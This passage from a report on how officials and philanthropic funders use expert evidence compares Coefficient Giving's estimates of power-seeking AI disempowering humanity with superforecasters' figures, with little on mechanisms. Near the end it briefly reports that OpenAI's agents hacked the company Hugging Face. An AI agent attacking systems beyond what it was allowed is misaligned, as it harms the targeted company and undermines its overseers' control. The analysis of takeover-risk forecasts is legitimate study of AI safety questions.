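| Seven British select committees | Academics | Implemented by government | 1997–2010 | About 40% |
| FDA committee votes on drugs | Academics | Agency action matched the vote | 2010–2021 | 88% |
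| FDA committee votes on drugs and devices | Academics | Agency action matched the vote | 2008–2015 | 78% |
| City trials | Academics | City later used a tested message | Trials of 2015–2019 | 27% |
| ARPA-E review scores | Academics | Funded project was above the score cutoff | 2009–2015 | 45% |
| NIH review rankings | Government inspectors | Sampled grant was in rank order | Fiscal 2018 | 80% |

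The FDA has to decide on every application, so each vote can be compared with a decision, whereas a city can adopt nothing and never announce a decision. The grant rates cover only funded proposals and omit those that scored well but were rejected. Some city trials did not produce advice to go ahead, so the 30 per cent rate for clearly successful messages is a better comparison than the overall 27 per cent. The length of follow-up also matters, because a recommendation that seems abandoned after one year may take effect in the fourth.

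Bodies that grade their own influence can overstate it without being dishonest. They can favour recommendations the recipient was already planning to follow, decide when a partial response is good enough, and take credit for changes that would have happened anyway. GAO publishes a target for its implementation rate, which gives its staff a reason to write recommendations that agencies will carry out. Recipients have a similar motive, as British ministers did when they tallied their own progress on Clifford's plan. Self-grading cannot fully explain the high rates, though, because outsiders counted the FDA votes.

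### A starting range for advice on AI

A reasonable starting estimate is that a typical AI recommendation asking a national government for money, a rule or new staff has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of being coded "acted on" within two years. The British committee rate of about 40 per cent is the closest match, since those recommendations also concerned public policy and outsiders did the counting. The range extends lower because the code requires the funder to keep the experts' conditions, and because two years is a short time to pass a law or build anything. GAO's 78 per cent and the FDA's 88 per cent are too high to use, because GAO mostly recommends fixes to existing programmes and the FDA's advisers vote on decisions the agency must make anyway.

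The range is wide mainly because AI recommendations ask for such different things. Giving an existing testing institute more money resembles changing a letter the city already sends, and the chance of adoption could exceed 50 per cent. A new regulator or a legal duty on companies has no existing routine to build on, and its chance could easily be below 20 per cent. Political interest in AI also changes quickly, so ministers may be eager to adopt a recommendation one year and unwilling the next.

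Counting advice "acted on in part" as a success would raise the estimate, but it is unclear by how much. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72 per cent of 2,148 recommendations and other proposals since 2011 for reducing duplication and costs, and had partly addressed only another 5 per cent. The increase would probably be larger for a plan like Clifford's, where ministers often agreed to something narrower than he had proposed.

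All of these counts follow recommendations, votes, scores or tested messages, so a forecaster cannot use the range to estimate how often a government responds to a finding, such as a statement that a risk is serious.

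## How officials weigh the findings they are given

Public records rarely show how officials read and interpret findings, so several teams have studied this in experiments with politicians, civil servants and aid staff.

### Numbers that clash with an opinion

In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part in a survey. Danish councils often argue over whether public bodies or private firms should provide services, so the researchers first asked the councillors which they preferred. Later they showed some of them how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with two invented schools, and asked which school performed better. Other councillors judged two suppliers of road maintenance. The councillors could find the one right answer by turning the counts into percentages, which showed that one supplier had satisfied 84 per cent of its users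 and the other 75 per cent.

When the researchers called the suppliers A and B, 73 to 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When they labelled one supplier public and the other private, councillors whose views best fitted the figures answered correctly 84 to 98 per cent of the time, while those whose views clashed most with the figures were right only 38 to 61 per cent of the time. The effect was clear in three of the four comparisons and could have been chance in the fourth. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens made similar mistakes.

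The researchers gave the councillors one, three or five sets of figures on public and private rehabilitation after injuries, all pointing the same way. They expected the extra evidence to narrow the gap between how well supporters and opponents of the better provider read the figures. Where the private provider was better, the gap instead grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, because councillors who liked the result became better at reading it while the others hardly changed. The gap also grew where the public provider was better, though not by enough to rule out chance. Extra pages of supporting evidence may therefore do little to help a reader who dislikes the conclusion.

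Civil servants have a professional duty to be impartial, but they make the same kind of mistake. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development, then Britain's aid ministry, with a puzzle that compared two groups of cases. In the first group, 223 cases turned out well and 75 badly. In the second, 107 turned out well and 21 badly. The first group has more successes, which makes it the obvious answer, but the second is correct because it has the higher success rate, 84 per cent against 75.

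Of the staff who were told that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, 65 per cent answered correctly. Of those who were told that the figures showed how the incomes of the poorest people changed after some places raised the minimum wage, only 45 per cent answered correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Political opinion probably explains only part of that 20-point drop, because the minimum-wage question was also more complicated and staff may have found it harder to follow. To isolate the effect of opinion, Banuri and colleagues asked the staff how equal they thought incomes should be. Those with extreme views were 6 or 7 points less likely than neutral colleagues to read unwelcome minimum-wage figures correctly, but their views made no difference to the skin cream question. The gap between the two ends of the scale would be about 13 or 14 points, still well below most of the gaps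 among Danish councillors.

The same staff chose between two treatments for a new disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment would certainly save 4,000 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The gamble was recommended by 22 per cent, but by 65 per cent when the researchers described the options by the number of people who would die. The two versions differed slightly in content, because the first never said that everyone who was not saved would die. Even so, the results resemble those that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, after putting a similar question to students.

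### Good news and margins of error

A reader can also misjudge a finding without having any political stake in it. In the formula from the city trials, *w* was the weight that officials gave to a new result. Statistical theory says how large that weight should be:

weight on new result = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of new result)

Variance measures spread, so it is large when a belief is vague or a study is imprecise. If the belief and the study have equal variance, the person should move halfway from their old belief towards the study's result.

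Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared real readers with this standard. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment. After seeing results from two imaginary studies, including one that was better or worse than they had expected, they assigned the probabilities again. Some results had a narrow confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, and others had a wide one.

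People gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new result and 1 means adopting it outright. The difference fell to about 0.08, which could be chance, when Vivalt and Coville excluded everyone whose implied weight was below 0 or above 1. People also paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, although this result was less consistent. Vivalt and Coville calculated that someone with both habits who read six typical studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 4.1, and the range they thought plausible would be 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers were not detectably less biased than policymakers. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

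Uncertainty still affected how people allocated money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a small sum among cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Seeing larger effects raised the share for cash payments by 7.1 percentage points, and seeing wide intervals lowered it by 8.4.

American local officials seem to pay little attention to how researchers reached a result. In *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 officials pairs of invented programmes, randomly varying up to 15 facts about each. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend it if the evidence came from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group, a difference that could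 be due to chance. Raising the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 made a recommendation 3.2 points more likely. Officials also judged an evaluation more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, even when the method was the same.

Favourable political conditions raised the chance of a recommendation by 8.9 percentage points over unfavourable ones, and an existing process that the city could use raised it by 5.4. An existing process made a far bigger difference in the city trials. Officials may underestimate its importance, or they may recommend things their offices then fail to do. The survey is weak evidence about people who control large budgets, because only 0.7 per cent of those invited replied and most respondents were junior managers or front-line staff.

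### Mayors who changed policy

The best evidence that officials learn from research comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities to study 1,818 mayors due to attend its 2016 convention. They invited about half, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, they asked local officials whether the municipality was sending such letters.

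Attending the session raised the chance that a mayor's municipality used the tax reminder letters by 10 percentage points, compared with 32 per cent in the group that had not been invited. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the invitation itself raised use of the letters by roughly 4 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledged that the session may have worked by telling mayors that the letters existed or by reminding them about unpaid taxes. A plain recommendation without any research might have worked as well. Mayors also received template letters, according to Vivalt and Coville, so they had text they could use as well as evidence.

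In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. Their beliefs moved towards the results, and moved further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their beliefs. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their opinions or favoured good news over bad, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest biases.

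That conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result on good news. The difference may come from the methods, because they recorded how sure people were as well as their best guess. The Danish result is easier to reconcile with the Brazilian one, because few mayors object in principle to collecting taxes, whereas Danish councillors had long argued over private provision. Officials probably learn fairly well when they have no strong opinion, the policy is cheap and a trusted organisation brings them the evidence. Even on a contested question, about half of the Danish councillors whose views clashed most with the figures read them correctly.

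### Different research for different parties

Officials can also avoid unwelcome findings by relying on different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 from politically aligned think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

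The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers had citations from both, compared with the 12 to 13 per cent expected if party made no difference. A paper cited by only one document cannot have citations from both sides, so Furnas and colleagues also looked at papers with at least two citations. In Congress, 31 per cent of these had citations from both parties, when 59 per cent would be expected.

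People can cite different research without misreading any of it. Furnas and colleagues compared a left-of-centre think tank's document on the minimum wage with a right-of-centre one. The first cited research on how the minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the second cited almost nothing but research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both. Each may have summarised its own papers fairly. A citation also does not prove that a paper influenced a decision, and the congressional documents include witness statements as well as the committees' own reports.

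### How conditions get lost

Even a reader with no preference can miss how sure the experts were. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked American volunteers what probabilities these words conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean well below 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10, even when they could consult the definitions. A 2014 follow-up in 24 countries also found that people interpreted the words as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

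Vivalt and Coville's readers were too sure of what they had read. Although this seems at first to be the opposite mistake, both groups treated strong and weak evidence as more alike than they were. A reader who does this will take a firm warning too lightly and a tentative one too seriously.

Caveats can also disappear when officials rewrite an assessment for the public. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for British ministers, told them that its information on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy". The dossier that the government published that September did not make such warnings clear enough. In 2004 a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reviewed the intelligence the government had used before the 2003 invasion and called this a serious weakness. It thought readers might have believed the intelligence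 was fuller and firmer than it was.

Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion and concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. The chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee was in charge of the dossier's text, so the people who knew the warnings best helped produce the version that underplayed them. The dossier also repeated a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this probably referred to battlefield munitions. Foreign readers of the 1966 translation review similarly missed a qualification, its condition about demand.

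### Which results apply to AI

Most of these experiments concern programmes that somebody has already tested, such as school meals or reminder letters. AI assessments are often about events that have not happened, such as people losing control of AI systems, so they have no measured effect to impress a reader. Spohn and colleagues' result on large effects is therefore little help in understanding how officials read such forecasts. It is probably more relevant to tests of AI models, which produce scores. An impressive score could lead officials to think the test was better designed than it was.

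Officials' neglect of uncertainty probably carries over to AI forecasts, and it may do more harm there, because the uncertainty is often the most important part of a forecast. A reader who pays little attention to ranges could easily remember only one of the three paths that Bengio and colleagues thought plausible for AI progress up to 2030.

The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about which news is good. A ministry that has promised economic growth may welcome fast progress that alarms a safety institute. Some readers may give more weight to bad news. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* describes research on the public in which people who strongly believed in man-made warming changed their views far more when a forecast was worse than expected than when it was better. Officials who already worry about AI may react similarly,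 so a forecaster needs to know what each reader already believed.

Officials are probably more likely to misread findings for political reasons when their opinions are already settled. Many are unlikely to have fixed views about methods for testing AI models, and they may read evidence on them as fairly as the Danish councillors read figures about schools A and B. They may read findings about discrimination by AI systems less fairly. *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* reported that the two American parties cited more of the same research in economics than on race or gender. An assessment covering both discrimination and economic growth could therefore reach both parties, with each citing a different chapter.

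The disease question comes closest to an AI risk assessment because it concerned a future danger with stated probabilities. It applies most directly to assessments that compare possible responses, and many evidence syntheses do not.

The experiments also mostly tested people alone, for a few minutes at a time. Ministries have colleagues and briefings, but these do not remove the problem. Vivalt and Coville note that senior decision-makers often rely on briefings from the kind of people they tested, so a briefing can contain a mistake before it reaches a minister. Discussion may correct some mistakes. Banuri and colleagues gave 81 British aid economists the minimum-wage and disease questions at a retreat, first individually and later in pairs. Accuracy on the minimum-wage question rose by 12 per cent, though some of that may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce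 the effect of describing the disease outcomes in terms of deaths.

### What an author can change

The way findings are presented can make officials respond more to the size of an effect. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that 192 employees of 22 US government agencies took part in an experiment on this in 2021. According to Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, each person read about six invented programmes that varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they affected the final goal or only a step towards it. For each programme, the officials gave the highest cost at which they would support funding it.

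Toma and Bell measured sensitivity on a scale where 1 means that doubling a programme's impact doubles the amount an official would pay. The officials scored 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the amount they would pay by only about a quarter. Some of this may reflect sound judgement, since an official can have good reasons to support a small programme. But showing officials two similar programmes side by side raised the score by 0.26, and giving them a calculator that showed the yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. The officials could have worked out everything in the calculator themselves, so the low score must have come partly from the difficulty of the comparison. In a separate sample of 500 members of the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the improvement.

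Experience did not reliably make up for unclear presentation. Toma and Bell found that officials who had made similar funding judgements in their jobs were more sensitive to impact, but the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that experience with evaluation made no difference.

Several changes follow for someone writing an AI assessment, though nobody in these experiments tested them on AI findings.

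- Put the number beside the probability word each time it matters. A definition in an annex is of little use to someone who reads only the summary.
- Write the condition into the sentence that states the finding. An official who quotes "novices gained useful help when they had expert supervision" has to cut the sentence to lose the condition. This advice rests on cases such as the Iraq dossier and not on an experiment.
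- Convert counts into rates. The Danish and World Bank questions caught people who compared raw totals, and percentages would remove that trap, although a reader could still dislike the answer.
- Say how much evidence there is in plain numbers. Vivalt and Coville let 877 online workers spend tokens on study results that would help them improve a guess. The most precise result was worth about 40 tokens. The workers offered 22 when they saw its confidence interval and 26 when they saw the equivalent sample size. For the least precise result, worth about 5, they offered 17 and 15. Sample sizes helped, but only a little.
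- Give absolute and relative changes together. Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points. A risk that rises from 1 to 2 per cent has doubled, and it has also risen by one percentage point.
- Describe a choice by both the harm avoided and the harm that remains, so that the wording does not make the decision.
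- State the cost, the office that could do the work and the likely political obstacles. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to check 15,995 research documents and found that about 88 per cent described their method, about 30 per cent gave costs and fewer than 12 per cent mentioned the political context.

The last of these is hard for an evidence synthesis, but it can still report what existing safeguards cost and who runs them, because those are findings and not recommendations.

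Comparing risks side by side may also disappoint some experts. Toma and Bell's aids made officials more sensitive to impact in general, so a minor risk could look less urgent beside a major one. A committee whose members study different risks may therefore prefer to list the risks without ranking them. The funder can then choose from the list according to its own priorities, and outsiders will find it harder to show that it ignored the experts' judgement.

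## How philanthropic funders use expert assessments

A private foundation can ignore an expert assessment without explaining why, even if it hired the experts. British ministers, by contrast, have a duty to reply to select committees, and American agencies have a duty to reply to auditors.

Fewer people also take part in the decision. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the main funders of AI safety research. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute 12 days after first speaking to him.

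Foundations can choose which experts to consult, and many publish their worldview, so outsiders can roughly predict which conclusions they will welcome. The same freedom can protect unpopular work. For example, private money kept some of Donald Michie's research going after his official support shrank.

### What donors do with evidence

Greenhalgh and Montgomery of the University of Birmingham point out that few researchers have examined how rich donors use evidence. For a systematic review published in 2020, they searched ten databases and a range of websites and collected 686 records, from which nine studies qualified. None of the nine had been peer-reviewed, and they rated three as low in quality.

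Six of the nine studies reported that donors had trouble getting relevant, good evidence, and six reported that they lacked the people, time or money to use it. Three found that donors had trouble understanding it. Donors used evidence more when they could share knowledge easily and consult professional advisers, and when they accepted evidence other than experiments as credible.

Large AI funders have few of these practical problems, because they employ people to read and write research. Greenhalgh and Montgomery's review also suggested that many donors commit to a cause before they read or commission any research, and this point fits large AI funders better. That order is normal for a donor, though in a ministry it would look like deciding before the experts had begun. Evidence then mostly affects which projects within the cause get the money.

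### Coefficient Giving's own estimates

Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion to that work alone.

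Several of the assessments behind Open Philanthropy's spending came from its own staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system, then projected when someone could afford it, given cheaper chips, more efficient programs and larger budgets. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050.

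Cotra moved the date to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that most of the disputed assumptions had held up but that the forecast was about twenty years too late. That verdict depends on how transformative AI is defined. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that nothing has yet refuted a forecast of a tenfold rise in growth near 2050, and puts his own median at about 2045.

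Joe Carlsmith, another staff member, wrote a report in 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the question into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 per cent. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains 12 outside reviews that Open Philanthropy requested, with his replies. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, preferred to stay private.

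The reviewers' estimates ran from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with seven below Carlsmith's figure and five above it. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who still objects to the case for this risk. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought that multiplying the probabilities of many premises produces numbers that are too low.

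Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their probabilities with Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
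| People will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Building agents that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Some agents will seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
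| All six together | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42 per cent for the superforecasters and 21 per cent for Carlsmith. But the superforecasters were much more confident than he was that people would contain the damage. A funder could therefore quote them accurately as evidence for alarm or for calm, depending on which premises it cited. Their overall estimate of 1 per cent is also higher than the 0.2 per cent obtained by multiplying their six medians.

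Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward the superforecasters' lower estimate. He found few of their arguments persuasive, doubted how far to trust their record on questions decades away, and already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill counts for less. These are respectable reasons, but most of them would have applied to any number under 5 per cent that the superforecasters chose. He had also already raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent, a year after writing his report, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

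### Prizes for disagreeing

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists six winners, who shared $225,000. One first prize went to an argument that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another winner put the chance of AI systems deceiving their makers by default at under 1 per cent.

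When a reader asked how much the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest had changed the funder's mind, Schukraft replied that the entries, taken together, had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest had asked for the best challenges to the organisation's outlook, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk. Other readers asked which arguments had made any difference, since the judges did not endorse every winning claim. An earlier commenter on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) had said that judges more representative of the field would make the contest more credible. Schukraft answered that groupthink was a real concern and that staff had considered using outside judges.

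### Superforecasters against experts

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge, but they did not. One participant later complained, in a comment on Carlsmith's article, that their group had barely argued.

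Open Philanthropy then paid for a second attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were worried spent eight weeks on their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and by others in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

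The case for deferring to the superforecasters on AI has since weakened somewhat, though the case for deferring to the experts is little stronger. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. These were short-range questions, so the result cannot settle which group was right about extinction.

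Experts and superforecasters now give similar AI timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked both groups when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at reasonable cost. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Since mid-2025, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. The update contained no new forecast of extinction, so a funder cannot use it to show that the two groups' estimates of risk have converged.

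In its 2026 account of its growth, Coefficient Giving's first reason for urgency is that "many experts" now think transformative AI may come sooner, perhaps within a few years. The account uses neither group's figures on risk. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking also cites rapid progress, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using the tools. The institute's experts gave only a 25 per cent chance that AI would meet their strict definition by 2039, so "a few years" is at the early end of that panel's range. Coefficient Giving acknowledges its uncertainty and says most of its work would be worth doing even if AI takes much longer. Its second reason is that it expects other donors to arrive and wants organisations ready to use their money.

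Coefficient Giving has become less interested in forecasting as a cause of its own. It announced in its *Request for Proposals* in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, though it says its grantmakers still predict the results of their own grants.

### What the grants followed

The outcome codes can be applied to these assessments, with one caution. A foundation seldom records which finding led to which grant.

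| Conclusion | What the funder did | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI will probably arrive around 2050 (Cotra, 2020) | Accounts conflict | Not coded |
| The risk by 2070 is about 1 per cent (superforecasters, 2023) | Published the result; Carlsmith moved somewhat | Acknowledged only |
| AI is further away or less dangerous than the funder thinks (contest winners, 2023) | Paid prizes; judges' views moved little | Acknowledged only |
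| Superforecasters are much less worried than experts (tournament, 2023) | Paid a prize and funded a follow-up | Acknowledged only |
| Transformative AI may come sooner than expected (various experts, by 2026) | Almost tripled its AI safety commitments in a year | Acted on |

Open Philanthropy considered every conclusion that argued for less concern and gave some money to the work behind it, but there is no sign that these conclusions reduced its grants. This is partly selective reading, but a lower risk estimate need not change a grant. If the risk is 1 per cent instead of 5, preventing it is worth a fifth as much, other things being equal, but that may still be worth more than the alternatives by the funder's own standards. The superforecasters' estimates could have changed the spending only if Open Philanthropy had been nearly indifferent between these grants and the alternatives.

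The first row remains in dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had relied on timelines that were too long and risk estimates that were too low, and that these beliefs had determined how it spent its money. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views represented the organisation's and would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. He invited people with inside knowledge to correct him.

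A reply to the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at cases in which AI arrived within 30 years and the risk exceeded 10 per cent, because staff thought they could do more good there. That reasoning is sound whatever the central estimate is, so predicting a foundation's grants from its published median would be a mistake. If a funder thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that AI will come early, and that a dollar does five times as much good if it does, the early case is worth 1.25 units per dollar and the late case 0.75. Most of the money should then go to the early case, even though it is less likely.

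Other replies noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for people who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent was below that range. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people close to the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Grant records sorted by the timeline assumed for each grant would be better evidence than these recollections or Yudkowsky's.

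### Several recommenders and one pot of money

Coefficient Giving relies on its staff agreeing to back a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, uses several recommenders and does not require them to agree. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant, so the first $100,000 may be rated far more valuable than the third. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures. The donors state how much they value letting each recommender direct the money. Software then simulates how the recommenders would spend it, and the donors can adjust the result.

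In a simplified example, two recommenders control $200,000 each and spend it in turns, $100,000 at a time. Each gives the money to whichever applicant they value most at that point. The table shows invented values for the first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | 10, then 7 | 0, then 0 |
| Policy group | 6, then 5 | 6, then 5 |
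| Training course | 0, then 0 | 9, then 7 |

A gives everything to the laboratory, and B gives everything to the course. The policy group gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both recommenders like. If the fund had averaged the two sets of values and paid out in order of the averages, the policy group would have received $200,000 and the others $100,000 each.

Under this kind of system, an expert's conclusion can attract money if it fully convinces one recommender, even if the others dismiss it. ARPA-E programme directors similarly tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed. An author who softens a conclusion to win broad approval may do worse under this system than with a ministry. The choice of recommenders also matters more than their average opinion.

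### A foundation that reads for present harms

The Ford Foundation draws on much of the same research but funds different priorities. In November 2023, as governments met in Britain to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI, Ford and nine other American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for AI work in areas including democracy, civil rights, workers and corporate accountability. Ford had earlier helped fund the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, a year after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models.

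A foundation that ranks risks by the strength of the evidence, as Bengio did, will start with bias, and one that ranks them by severity, as Kyle did, will start with loss of control. Both could defend their choices using the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, but each leaves out findings that the report treats as serious, so both read selectively in the sense used here. How a foundation ranks risks probably predicts its response better than which reports it has read.

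### Paying for the experts

Critics accuse funders like these of paying for the expertise they then cite. Coefficient Giving has done both. Cotra and Carlsmith worked there when they wrote their assessments, and it paid for the superforecasters' review. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, before awarding the institute the prize. In 2026 it recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and which Coefficient Giving describes as a "public source of truth" on the subject.

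The record does not fit well with the simplest version of the charge, that the money buys agreement. The superforecasters estimated a lower risk than Carlsmith did, although his employer was paying them. A reply to Yudkowsky made the same point about AI progress. The tournament's superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had forecast $1 billion runs by 2025. If they had been trying to please the funder, they would have predicted faster progress.

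Yudkowsky thinks the bias is less obvious, and that an institution can pay for disagreement that makes it look open-minded while ignoring disagreement that would embarrass it. He cites the contest, where he says the winners predictably argued for longer timelines and lower risk while, in his view, events were moving in the opposite direction. He has some support, because at least one losing entry, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, argued that Cotra's method should lead to shorter timelines. But one losing entry is not much evidence of a pattern, and Schukraft had said that a different panel might reasonably have chosen differently.

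Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and member of the effective altruism movement, defended the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and lay out the reasoning for others to criticize. He granted that working for a big funder complicated matters, but thought this was less important than having someone do the work at all. Yudkowsky replied that earnest people can still end up with beliefs that suit their funders and friends.

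Open publication answers part of the charge. Readers can see who paid for Carlsmith's reviews and how far the reviewers disagreed with him, whereas Lighthill's readers could not know about the council's letter to him. It does not answer the objection that a funder decides which experts have salaries, and therefore which questions they study. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI when he arrived more than a decade ago. By 2026 some of the organisations that the funder had supported for years were among the obvious places to turn when something went wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving cited that work when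 it described a further grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. The expertise may be real, but a funder that wants independent support for its priorities needs some experts whose salaries it does not pay.

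## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed

Unlike a foundation, a legislature usually leaves a detailed public record of its choices, including successive versions of a bill, votes, staff analyses and letters requesting changes. Outsiders can therefore trace an assessment's conclusions into law, and sometimes see at what stage one was dropped.

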